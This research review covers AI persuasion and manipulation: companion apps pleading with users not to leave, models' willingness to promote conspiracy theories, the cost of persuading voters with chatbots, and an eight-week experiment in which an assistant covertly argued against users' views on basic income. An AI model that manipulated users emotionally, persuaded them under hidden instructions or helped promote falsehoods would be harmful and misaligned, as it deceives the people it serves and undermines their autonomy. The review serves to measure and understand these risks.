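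Companion apps can also use manipulation to keep people talking. In an experiment for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion either accepted this or tried one of five tactics, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that such tactics significantly increased engagement, and that five of six major companion apps used them. These tactics give an app more time to persuade people, even if they don't change opinions themselves.

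### From attachment to influence

None of these trials tested whether a chatbot can more easily persuade people who are attached to it. The closest measure in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was reliance, which includes acting on the chatbot's advice. Reliance was only 2.7 points higher with the warm versions. The subject of conversation mattered more, and people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth.

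Repeated exposure did strengthen one belief, that AI is conscious. It rose by 4.9 points after a month with a warm version of the chatbot, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. This suggests that some influence accumulates even when the chatbot isn't arguing for anything. But a chatbot that professes feelings bears directly on whether AI is conscious, and its warmth might not affect opinions on taxes or immigration.

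Warmth does not necessarily persuade people by building trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario with 407 participants. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to agree with it and rely on it. However, neither a warm tone nor tailored arguments had an indirect effect through trust, and the features that changed persuasion did not detectably change reliance. The experiment did not test whether months of companionship would matter more.

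### Ability across model generations

Researchers have not tested the ability to manipulate people across a series of models of increasing size or compute, so there is no scaling curve for manipulation like the one the levers study provides for open persuasion. Gausen reports, based on research with 16,000 participants, that AI systems are already better than humans at extracting secrets in deception games, but a comparison with humans does not show how fast the ability is growing.

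Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 participants, which Google ran to assess risk against its own thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no significant difference in the two models' effects on people.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, object that the test was too small, and point out that the estimated odds of switching sides more than doubled between the two models. Suppose 210 people talk to each model, half of them start on the opposite side, and 45% of those switch with the older model. Doubling the odds would raise this to 62%, a gap of 17 points. But the standard error on the difference would be about 7 points, so the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points or more. Google's result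 therefore cannot rule out a large improvement.

The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that newer models are more persuasive. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, while the three newer models in the table raised it by 16 to 23 points with similar prompts. The newer models also had a larger effect when arguing against the theories, so deception does not seem to have improved faster than persuasion in general. However, the comparison is not randomised, and the people who talked to the newer models were about 12 years younger on average and had longer conversations.

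### Willingness and safeguards

A model's influence also depends on whether it does what a manipulator asks. Costello and colleagues tested a fourth new model, GPT-5.2, which mostly did not promote conspiracy theories when told to. It complied in 21.4% of conversations, argued for the opposite side in 62.5% and openly refused in 15.6%. On average, telling it to promote a conspiracy theory lowered belief in the theory by 14.0 points.

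If people chose equally among the four new models, asking for conspiracy promotion would produce an average rise of about 11.6 points, almost the same as with GPT-4o, because one developer's safeguards would offset the greater effectiveness of the other three models. But a real manipulator would avoid GPT-5.2 and get an average rise of about 20 points from the others. One company's safeguards protect its users from being misled by its model, but they reduce the total effect much less when other capable models can still be used to promote conspiracies.

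Models' willingness to attempt harmful persuasion has not followed a steady trend. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found that many models refused to help with seriously harmful acts but agreed to persuade someone else to commit them. When Kowal and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on such topics less than 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35% of requests and Gemini 3 Pro with almost all of them, although Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 25% when it was set to reason for longer. Newer models can also be stricter, as Claude Fable 5.1 was in tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues.

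A model's willingness to help manipulators depends on its developer's choices, so a single release can abruptly change how much effect they can achieve, even if ability improves smoothly. After release, users can also alter open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to remove their safeguards, as Dalmiere and colleagues did, or to make them more persuasive, as in the levers study. A determined manipulator can therefore reach at least the ability of the best open-weight model, whatever the safeguards on commercial models.

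Removing safeguards from GPT-4o made little difference to its effect, because the released version already complied 97% of the time. Removing them would matter far more for a model that refuses as often as GPT-5.2. If such a model complied as often and persuaded as effectively as its three rival models, its average effect on belief in conspiracy theories would change from −14 points to about +20.

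## Estimates of cost and reach

A campaign or manipulator with a capable, compliant model still has to get people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues combined the results of two experiments with the prices of several ways to reach people to estimate what it costs to change one voter's position with a chatbot and with a conventional advertisement.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

The 10,417 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. In the first experiment, some of them talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Others watched either a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who could not afford college or a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot's instructions drew on techniques from training materials for canvassers, such as listening actively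 and acknowledging emotions. The conversations were short, with a median of about 99 words from the participant and 258 from the chatbot.

The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35, averaged over three questions on five-point scales. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points, so the chatbot's effect was no more durable than the video's. The chatbot told some participants that it was human, which made no detectable difference.

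The three-minute video was long for a political advertisement, and the researchers had picked it because it had done well in earlier research. In the second experiment, they used campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also added two issues, transgender people's access to restrooms and the conservative case against a $15 minimum wage. Across the three issues, the advertisements and the chatbot differed by about 0.1 percentage points in the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side, with a standard error of 1 point. On the five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better.

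### The price of a persuaded voter

In the first experiment, support for the tuition policy was still about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks. At that rate, a campaign needs about 20 conversations for each person whose position changes. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting conversations and, for each, divided the cost per conversation by 5% to estimate the cost per changed position.

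| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The middle row counts all 102 conversations in which the user made at least one statement. Only 73 of them reached a second statement. Counting only those raises the cost to about $73 per persuaded voter, and even those conversations may have been shorter than the ones that produced the 5-point effect.

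For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of an effect measured in a survey would remain in the real world. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduces a 5-point survey effect to 0.05 points. Practitioners told them that a thousand views had cost about $50 in the 2024 election. A campaign would then need 2,000 views to persuade one voter, at a cost of $100.

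The "traditional campaign methods" in this comparison are therefore only video advertisements. A "persuaded voter" is someone who supports a tuition policy they would not otherwise have supported. Changing a vote for president would probably cost far more, since Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on such choices is zero.

The result is almost the same in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* version. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports $48 to $75 for chatbots and the same $100 for traditional methods, and Simon gives the same figures.

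### Discounting both methods equally

Chen and colleagues call their calculation a bounding exercise. They assumed that advertisements lose 99% of their effect outside a survey and that chatbots lose none, and they acknowledge that this could favor chatbots. The table shows the results if both methods keep the same share of their effect.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
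|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341–526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80–123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

A view costs five cents and a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68, so a conversation has to change 48 to 74 times as many minds as a view to match its cost per mind changed. Conversations probably have some advantage, because a viewer can look away from an advertisement, while someone who types replies has at least read part of the conversation. But if advertisements keep more than about 2% of the effect measured in surveys, they cost less per mind changed than any of the three chatbot methods, even if the chatbots keep all of their effect.

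The price of a view is also uncertain. Google's figures for these advertisements were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, while practitioners reported $50. The evidence does not establish that chatbots were the cheaper method in 2025.

### Decay and newer models

The cost also depends on when the campaign needs the effect. The last row below assumes that 15% of the effect remains after ten months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, which covered different issues and measured attitudes on a different scale.

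| When the campaign counts | Remaining effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13 pp | $18–28 |
| After five weeks | 5 pp | $48–74 |
| After ten months | about 2 pp | $123–189 |

A campaign that holds its conversations in the last days before a vote pays less than half as much per persuaded voter as one that holds them five weeks earlier. However, Chen and colleagues note that advertising prices tend to rise as an election approaches, which would offset some of the saving.

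Newer models should lower the cost too. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le found an immediate effect of 20.3 points on the same tuition question. If the same proportion lasted five weeks, about 7.8 points would remain, and the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $31 and $47. This is a projection, because they did not measure the effect later. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much per conversation, and people who arrive through an advertisement may not read it all.

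### Why chatbots were harder to expand

Chen and colleagues concluded that campaigns could expand advertising much more easily than chatbot conversations, because viewers don't have to agree to watch an unskippable advertisement. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people, so an effect of 0.05 percentage points would mean 21,000 persuaded voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade 5,500.

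Meta has a much larger audience. Chen and colleagues calculate that if 130 million American adults saw the advertisement offering $1, it would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. That is more voters than the YouTube campaign would persuade, but it would take three times as many viewers. Per million viewers, the Meta campaign would persuade about 440 voters and the YouTube campaign about 500.

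The two methods hardly differ in scale on these numbers, but the case for advertising is stronger than this comparison implies. A party might get fewer conversations from Meta advertisements than the university that ran them, because people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other senders. A campaign can also show the same viewers another video the next week, whereas fewer than 1% of the people who saw the Meta invitation went on to hold a conversation of at least two statements. If advertisements kept 14% of their survey effect instead of 1%, the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000 people.

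### Attention and generation

All these estimates follow one formula:

**cost per persuaded person = (cost of attention + cost of generation) ÷ effect**

A campaign pays to get each person into a conversation (attention) and to run the model (generation). If, for illustration, attention costs $6 per person, generation costs $0.10 and the conversation persuades 10% of people, each persuaded person costs $61. Free generation would reduce this only to $60, but halving the cost of attention would reduce it to $31. Doubling the share of people persuaded to 20% would reduce it to $30.50.

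The cost of generating a conversation can be estimated from its length, because companies charge for models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. In Chen, Kalla and Le's November 2025 experiment, the median chatbot wrote 757 words, or about 1,000 tokens. A model also has to read its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply. With seven replies and instructions of 1,000 tokens, that comes to about 11,000 tokens.

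At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the conversation costs just under five cents, about what Chen and colleagues paid. It would cost half a cent with a model priced at a tenth of those rates, and about 48 cents with one priced at ten times those rates or one that wrote far more text while reasoning. With the unpaid Meta campaign's attention cost and a 5-point effect, this hundredfold range raises the cost per persuaded voter only from about $73 to $82.

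Generating content was a much larger concern a few years ago. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser modelled propagandists who could pay people either to write posts or to check a language model's drafts. Musser estimated that a model would save money even if only about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%.

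Models have since become reliable enough to argue without a human editor. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, the chatbots carried out the persuasion task in every conversation, and in the second, only one conversation contained a refusal. Chatbots can also answer objections, unlike prewritten posts. But these improvements do not reduce a propagandist's cost of finding readers, which Musser's model of content production does not include.

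If attention became free, the only cost would be generating the conversations. At five cents a conversation and a 5-percentage-point effect, each persuaded voter would cost $1. Most of the possible fall in price from $74 to $1 therefore depends on attention becoming cheaper.

### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Digital messages differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness, according to the paper on exposure discussed earlier. Chen, Kalla and Le also found fairly small differences in persuasiveness. In November 2025, their most persuasive model had 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive. By comparison, the highest estimate of the price of a thousand YouTube views was more than 18 times the lowest.

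Suppose a post has 1,000 viewers and persuades one of them. Making it twice as persuasive would persuade one more person. Showing it to a hundred times as many people would persuade 99 more, if the new viewers are as easy to persuade. They may be harder to persuade, because many people scroll past popular posts or already agree with them. View counts therefore probably exaggerate the effect of reach.

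Cheap generation can help a campaign gain reach by letting it publish more posts. If one post in a thousand becomes popular, a campaign that publishes ten has a 1% chance of at least one success, and a campaign that publishes a thousand has a 63% chance. This advantage shrinks when everybody publishes more, since people do not read more posts just because more are available.

### AI phone calls

A phone call reaches people who have not asked to talk, so it could avoid the need to advertise for volunteers. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues tested AI callers in a study published in *PNAS*. They recruited about 4,300 American adults through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025, according to *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive* (Dolan, 2026). Participants first answered three questions on defence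 spending and three on aid to the poor, and the researchers then assigned each person one of the two subjects.

Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes AI phone calls that lasted two to three minutes. Software transcribed what the person said, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices spoke it. The AI asked for the person's position and then argued for the opposite one. On average, opinions moved towards the AI's side.

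The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a male voice would be more persuasive, and overall it was not. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary on their laboratory's website, reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. This effect was reportedly small, and the analysis behind it was exploratory. People also changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor.

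The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people by voice in a very short time. But the participants had joined a survey and knew in advance that they would be dealing with an AI, so the experiment does not show how many strangers would answer the phone or stay on the line.

In a phone bank, unlike in Meta advertising, much of the cost of getting people's attention is labour, which AI can replace. Suppose that one call attempt in 50 leads to a conversation. A human caller who earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each attempt is paid more than $8 before the conversation starts and another dollar during it. If an automated attempt costs one cent and the conversation costs 20 cents, the AI's total is $0.70. If both kinds of conversation have a lasting effect of 2 percentage points, each persuaded voter costs about $467 with the human caller and $35 with the AI.

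These figures are illustrative, and the saving could disappear as more callers use AI. At one cent per attempt, every campaign, business and fraudster can afford to call everybody, and people will answer less often. If only one attempt in 500 leads to a conversation, the AI's cost per conversation rises to $5.20 and the cost per persuaded voter to $260. Most of the harm from this decline falls on everyone else who uses the phone rather than on the caller who causes it.

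### Text messages and everyday assistants

AI texting has the same economics, and American campaigns are already trying it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published shortly before the November 2026 elections, reports that AI agents can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. The price per conversation depends on how many people reply, and that figure would come from records of those elections.

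People may also dislike being approached. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines the penalties that people in the US and the UK attach to persuasion and to the use of AI. Participants imagined a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about an issue and trying to change their opinion. People may react differently to a real message than to an imagined one, but a campaign that annoys ten people for each one it persuades could lose votes even if each conversation costs very little.

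Chatbots that people already use are the cheapest way to reach them, because the company that runs a chatbot pays nothing extra to start a political conversation with someone who has opened it to ask about something else. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six major chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, think chatbots will inevitably affect elections as they replace search engines.

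Messages that reach people at low cost can also have little effect, however. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an everyday chatbot argued covertly whenever an economic policy came up, and support shifted by about 1 percentage point. If the extra generation cost five cents per user, each persuaded person would still cost only $5. But few organisations could persuade people at this price, because an outside campaign would need the chatbot company's cooperation or control of its model. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors could gain control of assistants that people treat as authorities on politics.

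Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf, could raise or lower the price of reaching people. An agent that chooses its user's news could deliver political messages at almost no cost. One that screens calls and texts could make strangers' messages much harder to deliver, so a campaign's AI would spend much of its time talking to other AI systems.

### Small contests and narrow groups

Cheap persuasion should affect spending most in contests where little money is at stake. Suppose a town of 5,000 voters is about to reject a building project by 100 votes, and a developer would gain $10,000 if it passed. The developer needs 51 people to switch sides, which costs about $3,800 at $74 each. If producing an advertisement and hiring a campaign firm cost another $10,000 upfront, the developer won't run a campaign. If the only upfront cost is $500 to set up a chatbot, the whole campaign costs about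 $4,300, which is less than the developer would gain.

But it may not be possible to change 51 votes at that price. In the trial of the paid Meta advertisement, about one viewer in 113 had a conversation of at least two statements with the chatbot. If every voter in the town saw the advertisement, about 44 would have such a conversation, and a 5-point effect would change about two votes. To change 51, the chatbot would have to talk to about a fifth of the electorate.

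This problem is the same in a town of any size. A city with a hundred times as many voters would yield a hundred times as many conversations, but overturning a 2-point margin there would also require a hundred times as many switched votes. A campaign with a small budget could therefore afford to recruit voters through advertisements to talk to a chatbot in a small contest, but this could change the result only if the contest was extremely close. Calls or texts that reached a fifth of voters would have a much larger effect, particularly in ballot measures, where campaign contact has moved votes more than in general elections.

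Narrow groups within a large contest are a better fit, because the campaign can add up small gains from many of them. Whether a group is worth approaching depends on its size and on the cost of preparing a campaign for it, such as translating material and hiring people who speak the group's language:

**smallest worthwhile group = preparation cost ÷ [reach × effect × (value of a vote − cost of persuading a voter)]**

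An illustrative campaign values a vote at $100, pays $74 for each voter it persuades, reaches 5% of any group and persuades 5% of those it reaches. If preparing to approach a group costs $2,000, the smallest group worth approaching has about 31,000 members. A chatbot that already speaks the group's language might cut the preparation cost to $50, which would lower the minimum to about 770 members. If the cost of persuading a voter also halved to $37, the minimum would fall to about 320.

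When the cost per voter is above $100, no group is worth approaching, whatever its size. Just below $100, only enormous groups are worth approaching. A campaign may therefore ignore minorities entirely as the price falls from $500 to $100, then start contacting many of them over a much smaller drop. Like the threshold in Kunievsky's model, this one comes from the buyer's budget, and voters are no easier to persuade than before.

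## A field experiment in everyday chatbot use

A chatbot company can reach its users at almost no cost, but only in the conversations they choose to have. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. To influence users without their noticing, a company would have to wait for a suitable subject to come up. Velez and colleagues tested how much this covert approach could achieve.

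### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a chatbot built for the study. The chatbot had web search and a voice mode, and it could import people's preferences from the chatbot they already used. The 4,423 people who enrolled spent about four weeks getting used to it through paid tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

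The assistant used by the 1,422 people in the stealth group had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. A control group of 1,106 used the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. The other two groups had a survey conversation about autumn instead.

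The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They measured attitudes with three questions on five-point scales. One standard deviation (SD) was about 1.4 points. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
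| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The evidence that stealth persuasion had any effect is only moderate, because its interval just touches zero, though the result passes the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues preregistered (p = 0.025). The evidence that stealth persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion is strong, because the upper end of the stealth interval is less than a quarter of the lower end of the open one. On the yes-or-no question, the interval runs from a slight backfire to a gain of 3.7 points, enough to swing a close referendum.

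The comparison favours the open conversation in that the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some people in the stealth group had last encountered the argument weeks before the survey. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would still be about 0.14 SD a month later, four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey after four weeks to measure persistence directly, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

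### Few chances to persuade

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention UBI, so the researchers changed the platform for all three groups. They added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money and the economy. Exposure nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks, though 40% of the stealth group never saw a mention during the eight weeks. The researchers estimate that reaching the same level without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

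Some of the 60% who saw a mention of UBI never saw an argument, because the assistant sometimes brought up the topic without arguing its assigned side. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant argued that side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person over eight weeks.

One reason is that people seldom talked about suitable subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday money and work in 4.5%. The assistant would have had even fewer opportunities with other political issues, as immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

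Each person had about 18 conversations that offered an opening for UBI, and the stealth assistant mentioned it in only 11% of them. A more capable model might find natural ways to use more of these openings, so better models could expose users more often as well as make each exposure more effective. An assistant that used every opening would mention UBI about nine times as often, though users would be more likely to notice.

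### Weak arguments when they arrived

The 0.034 SD figure is an intention-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to the stealth assistant, including the many who never saw the argument, with everyone who was not. A company deciding whether to change its chatbot's instructions would want this number, because many of its users would never see the argument either.

To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, researchers cannot simply compare them with the rest of the stealth group, since people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from people who do not. They can instead divide the overall effect by the share of people whose exposure the assignment changed. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who met the argument by 51 percentage points:

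**effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD**

Velez and colleagues' exact figure is 0.068 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.136). This is a complier estimate, the average effect on people who encountered the argument because of their assigned group. It assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone who never had a conversation arguing the assigned side. If neutral or hedged mentions also moved some people, the arguments themselves had a smaller effect than 0.068 SD.

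The open conversation had about ten times the effect of stealth. The gap is a factor of two because the stealth argument was rarely delivered, multiplied by a factor of five because it was weaker when it was delivered. Simon had argued nearly three months earlier that winning attention would be the hard part. That is true here only if attention means more than exposure, because a company that showed every user its argument in this form would still move them by only about 0.07 SD.

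The effect was probably weak partly because it faded. Among the 24% of respondents who had an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, the complier estimate was 0.14 SD, compared with 0.087 SD for openings in the previous week. The researchers did not randomise who had a recent opening, and the assistant did not use every one, but the pattern suggests that the effect shrank by roughly half within days or weeks. The message itself would then account for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

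The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. But people who saw the argument did so in about 2.7 conversations on average, which comes to very roughly 150 words over the eight weeks. That total is not much smaller than 212, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A few remarks at the end of answers about something else may persuade less than the same number of words in a single discussion of UBI, where people have to think about the subject and the chatbot can answer their objections. The case against UBI was also softer, because the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits first.

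### Hidden persuasion on a chosen subject

Persuasion can be effective even when its intent is hidden. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Half got a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half got a balanced version. Afterwards, the first group was 0.17 SD more favourable to social media (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), five times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion about UBI. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

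Other experiments in which the topic was fixed in advance had similar results. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), voters who discussed a policy with a model steered to persuade them moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. Without steering, the same models had no detectable effect.

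*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports much larger effects among people who did not realise that a chatbot was trying to change their moral judgments, and these effects grew over two weeks. The study had only 53 participants, and most other follow-ups have found that effects fade, so the growth needs to be tested with more people.

Hidden influence can be very strong when it concerns what the user came to do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them. When the researchers also told the chatbot to conceal what it was doing, the figure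 fell to 40.7%.

Concealment therefore roughly halved the chatbot's effect over the 20% expected by chance, but the effect was still large. Shoppers had to choose a book, probably had no firm view of most of the books, and saw the sales pitch in the same conversation in which they chose. The UBI assistant had none of these advantages. The closest political equivalent is a voter asking a chatbot whom to vote for, which people rarely do.

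### Whether more exposure had more effect

If the total effect of AI persuasion is going to rise abruptly, people who encounter an argument more often should eventually change their views disproportionately more. Velez and colleagues did not assign people to different amounts of exposure. As a substitute, they replayed each person's earlier conversations with the persuasive instruction switched on and counted how often the assistant would have raised UBI. These conversations took place before the experiment, so it could not have affected the measure.

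The measure predicted exposure well. In the stealth group, the third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But the attitudes of the third with the most predicted openings did not shift more. An increase of one SD in predicted openings changed the effect on attitudes by −0.003 SD (95% interval −0.045 to 0.038).

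That interval is wide compared with an average effect of 0.034. The table shows what several dose–response curves would imply if the average stayed the same.

| Effect grows in proportion to | Effect in lowest third (SD) | Effect in highest third (SD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat) | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0 |
| The number of conversations | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| Its square | 0.012 | 0.070 | 0.06 |
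| Its cube | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.08 |

If predicted openings follow a bell curve, the top of the interval corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 SD between the highest and lowest thirds. All four curves fit, though the last one barely does. The data are equally compatible with an effect that shrinks as exposure rises. The result therefore provides no evidence of a dose–response relationship, but it does not show that more exposure has no effect.

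The narrow range of doses is a bigger problem than the width of the interval. Participants in each group averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so the experiment compares a very small dose with a slightly larger one, like comparing one unit of input with two on the S-shaped curve described at the start. It doesn't measure the effect on somebody who encounters the argument twenty times.

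One comparison weakly suggests that exposure did matter. The assistant found it easier to bring up arguments for UBI than against it, so opponents of UBI, whom it argued towards UBI, saw it mentioned in 3.0 conversations on average, compared with 1.8 for supporters. Opponents moved by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022, even though the open conversation had moved supporters more (0.42, compared with 0.22 for opponents). The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the arguments for UBI were also more direct, so the number of mentions may not explain the difference.

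Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up either. Seven estimates during the treatment period ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. But each survey included only one question about UBI, and each estimate had a margin of error of about ±0.035 SD, as large as the final effect. These surveys could not have detected a steady rise from zero to 0.034 SD, which would take a much larger trial to find.

### What users noticed

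People in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it and to keep using it (both by 0.11 SD, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.20). The hidden instruction's effect on willingness to keep using the assistant was about three times as large as its effect on views about UBI.

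They did not trust the assistant less, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. The message counts are weak evidence that bias is harmless to a company, because the researchers paid participants $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, whereas a paying customer who feels the same irritation can leave.

A more forceful campaign would be easier to notice. Compared with people who had chatted about autumn, those who had the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them. That difference was about twelve times as large as the one for the stealthy conversation, while the persuasive effect was roughly ten times as large. Stealth therefore made the campaign less noticeable mainly by making it weaker. Velez and colleagues also used an AI system trained to predict users' preferences to compare stealthy and openly persuasive replies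 to the same opening message. It picked the stealthy reply in 67% of pairs.

Losing customers could make persuasion much more expensive for an AI company. The earlier estimate of $5 per persuaded person covered only the cost of generating text. If the bias persuaded one user in a hundred but also drove away one in a hundred, and each lost user was worth $50 in future revenue, the cost would rise to $55 per persuaded person. That is about what an outside campaign would pay to recruit strangers through advertisements. The departure rate is invented, since the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

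A company may lose less trust when people can see that it is trying to influence them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an early trial of advertisements had no impact on the company's measures of consumer trust. Those advertisements are labelled and separate from the chatbot's answers, whereas the UBI arguments were part of the answers.

Bias can also attract users who share it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites early evidence that Republicans on the social network X tend to choose Grok for fact-checks over the more neutral Perplexity. Velez and colleagues' assistant always argued against the user's position, which is probably the most irritating kind of bias. A company that promoted a single view would annoy only the users who disagreed with it, though those are the users it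 would need to persuade.

In He and colleagues' experiments with 705 people, chatbots with a left-wing or right-wing slant changed how much participants trusted news headlines, even when the slant opposed their own politics. Participants had to use the chatbots to check those headlines, so these conversations were again about a set subject.

### Reasons to expect more or less elsewhere

Several features of the experiment made stealth persuasion easier than usual. UBI is a low-profile issue with supporters in both parties, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in prominent elections. Paying participants kept them talking, and the changes to the platform steered them towards economics.

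Other features of the experiment limited the assistant's ability to persuade. Its instruction allowed only a remark or two, and a second AI model checked each insertion and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The researchers changed only the instructions, without training the model to persuade or biasing the sources it found through web search. A company could also push a general left-wing or right-wing slant, which would give the assistant chances to persuade in far more conversations, but outside auditors would then have more answers in which to detect the slant.

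The default model, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning switched off, was well behind the best models of late 2026. Only 28% of participants used the stronger alternative, Claude Sonnet 5, during the treatment period. In a separate test, open conversations about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and by 0.82 SD with Claude. If Claude had the same advantage in passing remarks, using it throughout would raise the stealth effect from 0.034 SD to at most about 0.05 SD, a small absolute gain because so little of the persuasion reaches anyone.

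Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. The warnings Orchinik and Rand tested cut persuasion by 48%. If the consent form had the same effect, stealth persuasion would have moved unwarned people by about 0.065 SD. But those warnings came immediately before a conversation, whereas participants here had read the form weeks earlier.

Longer use might make an assistant more influential. Trust in the assistant in this experiment rose slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues found that people came to see a chatbot as more competent over five days. In the stealth group, people who already trusted the assistant moved by 0.060 SD and the rest by 0.021 SD, but this difference could easily be chance. Nobody has tested an assistant that people have relied on for years.

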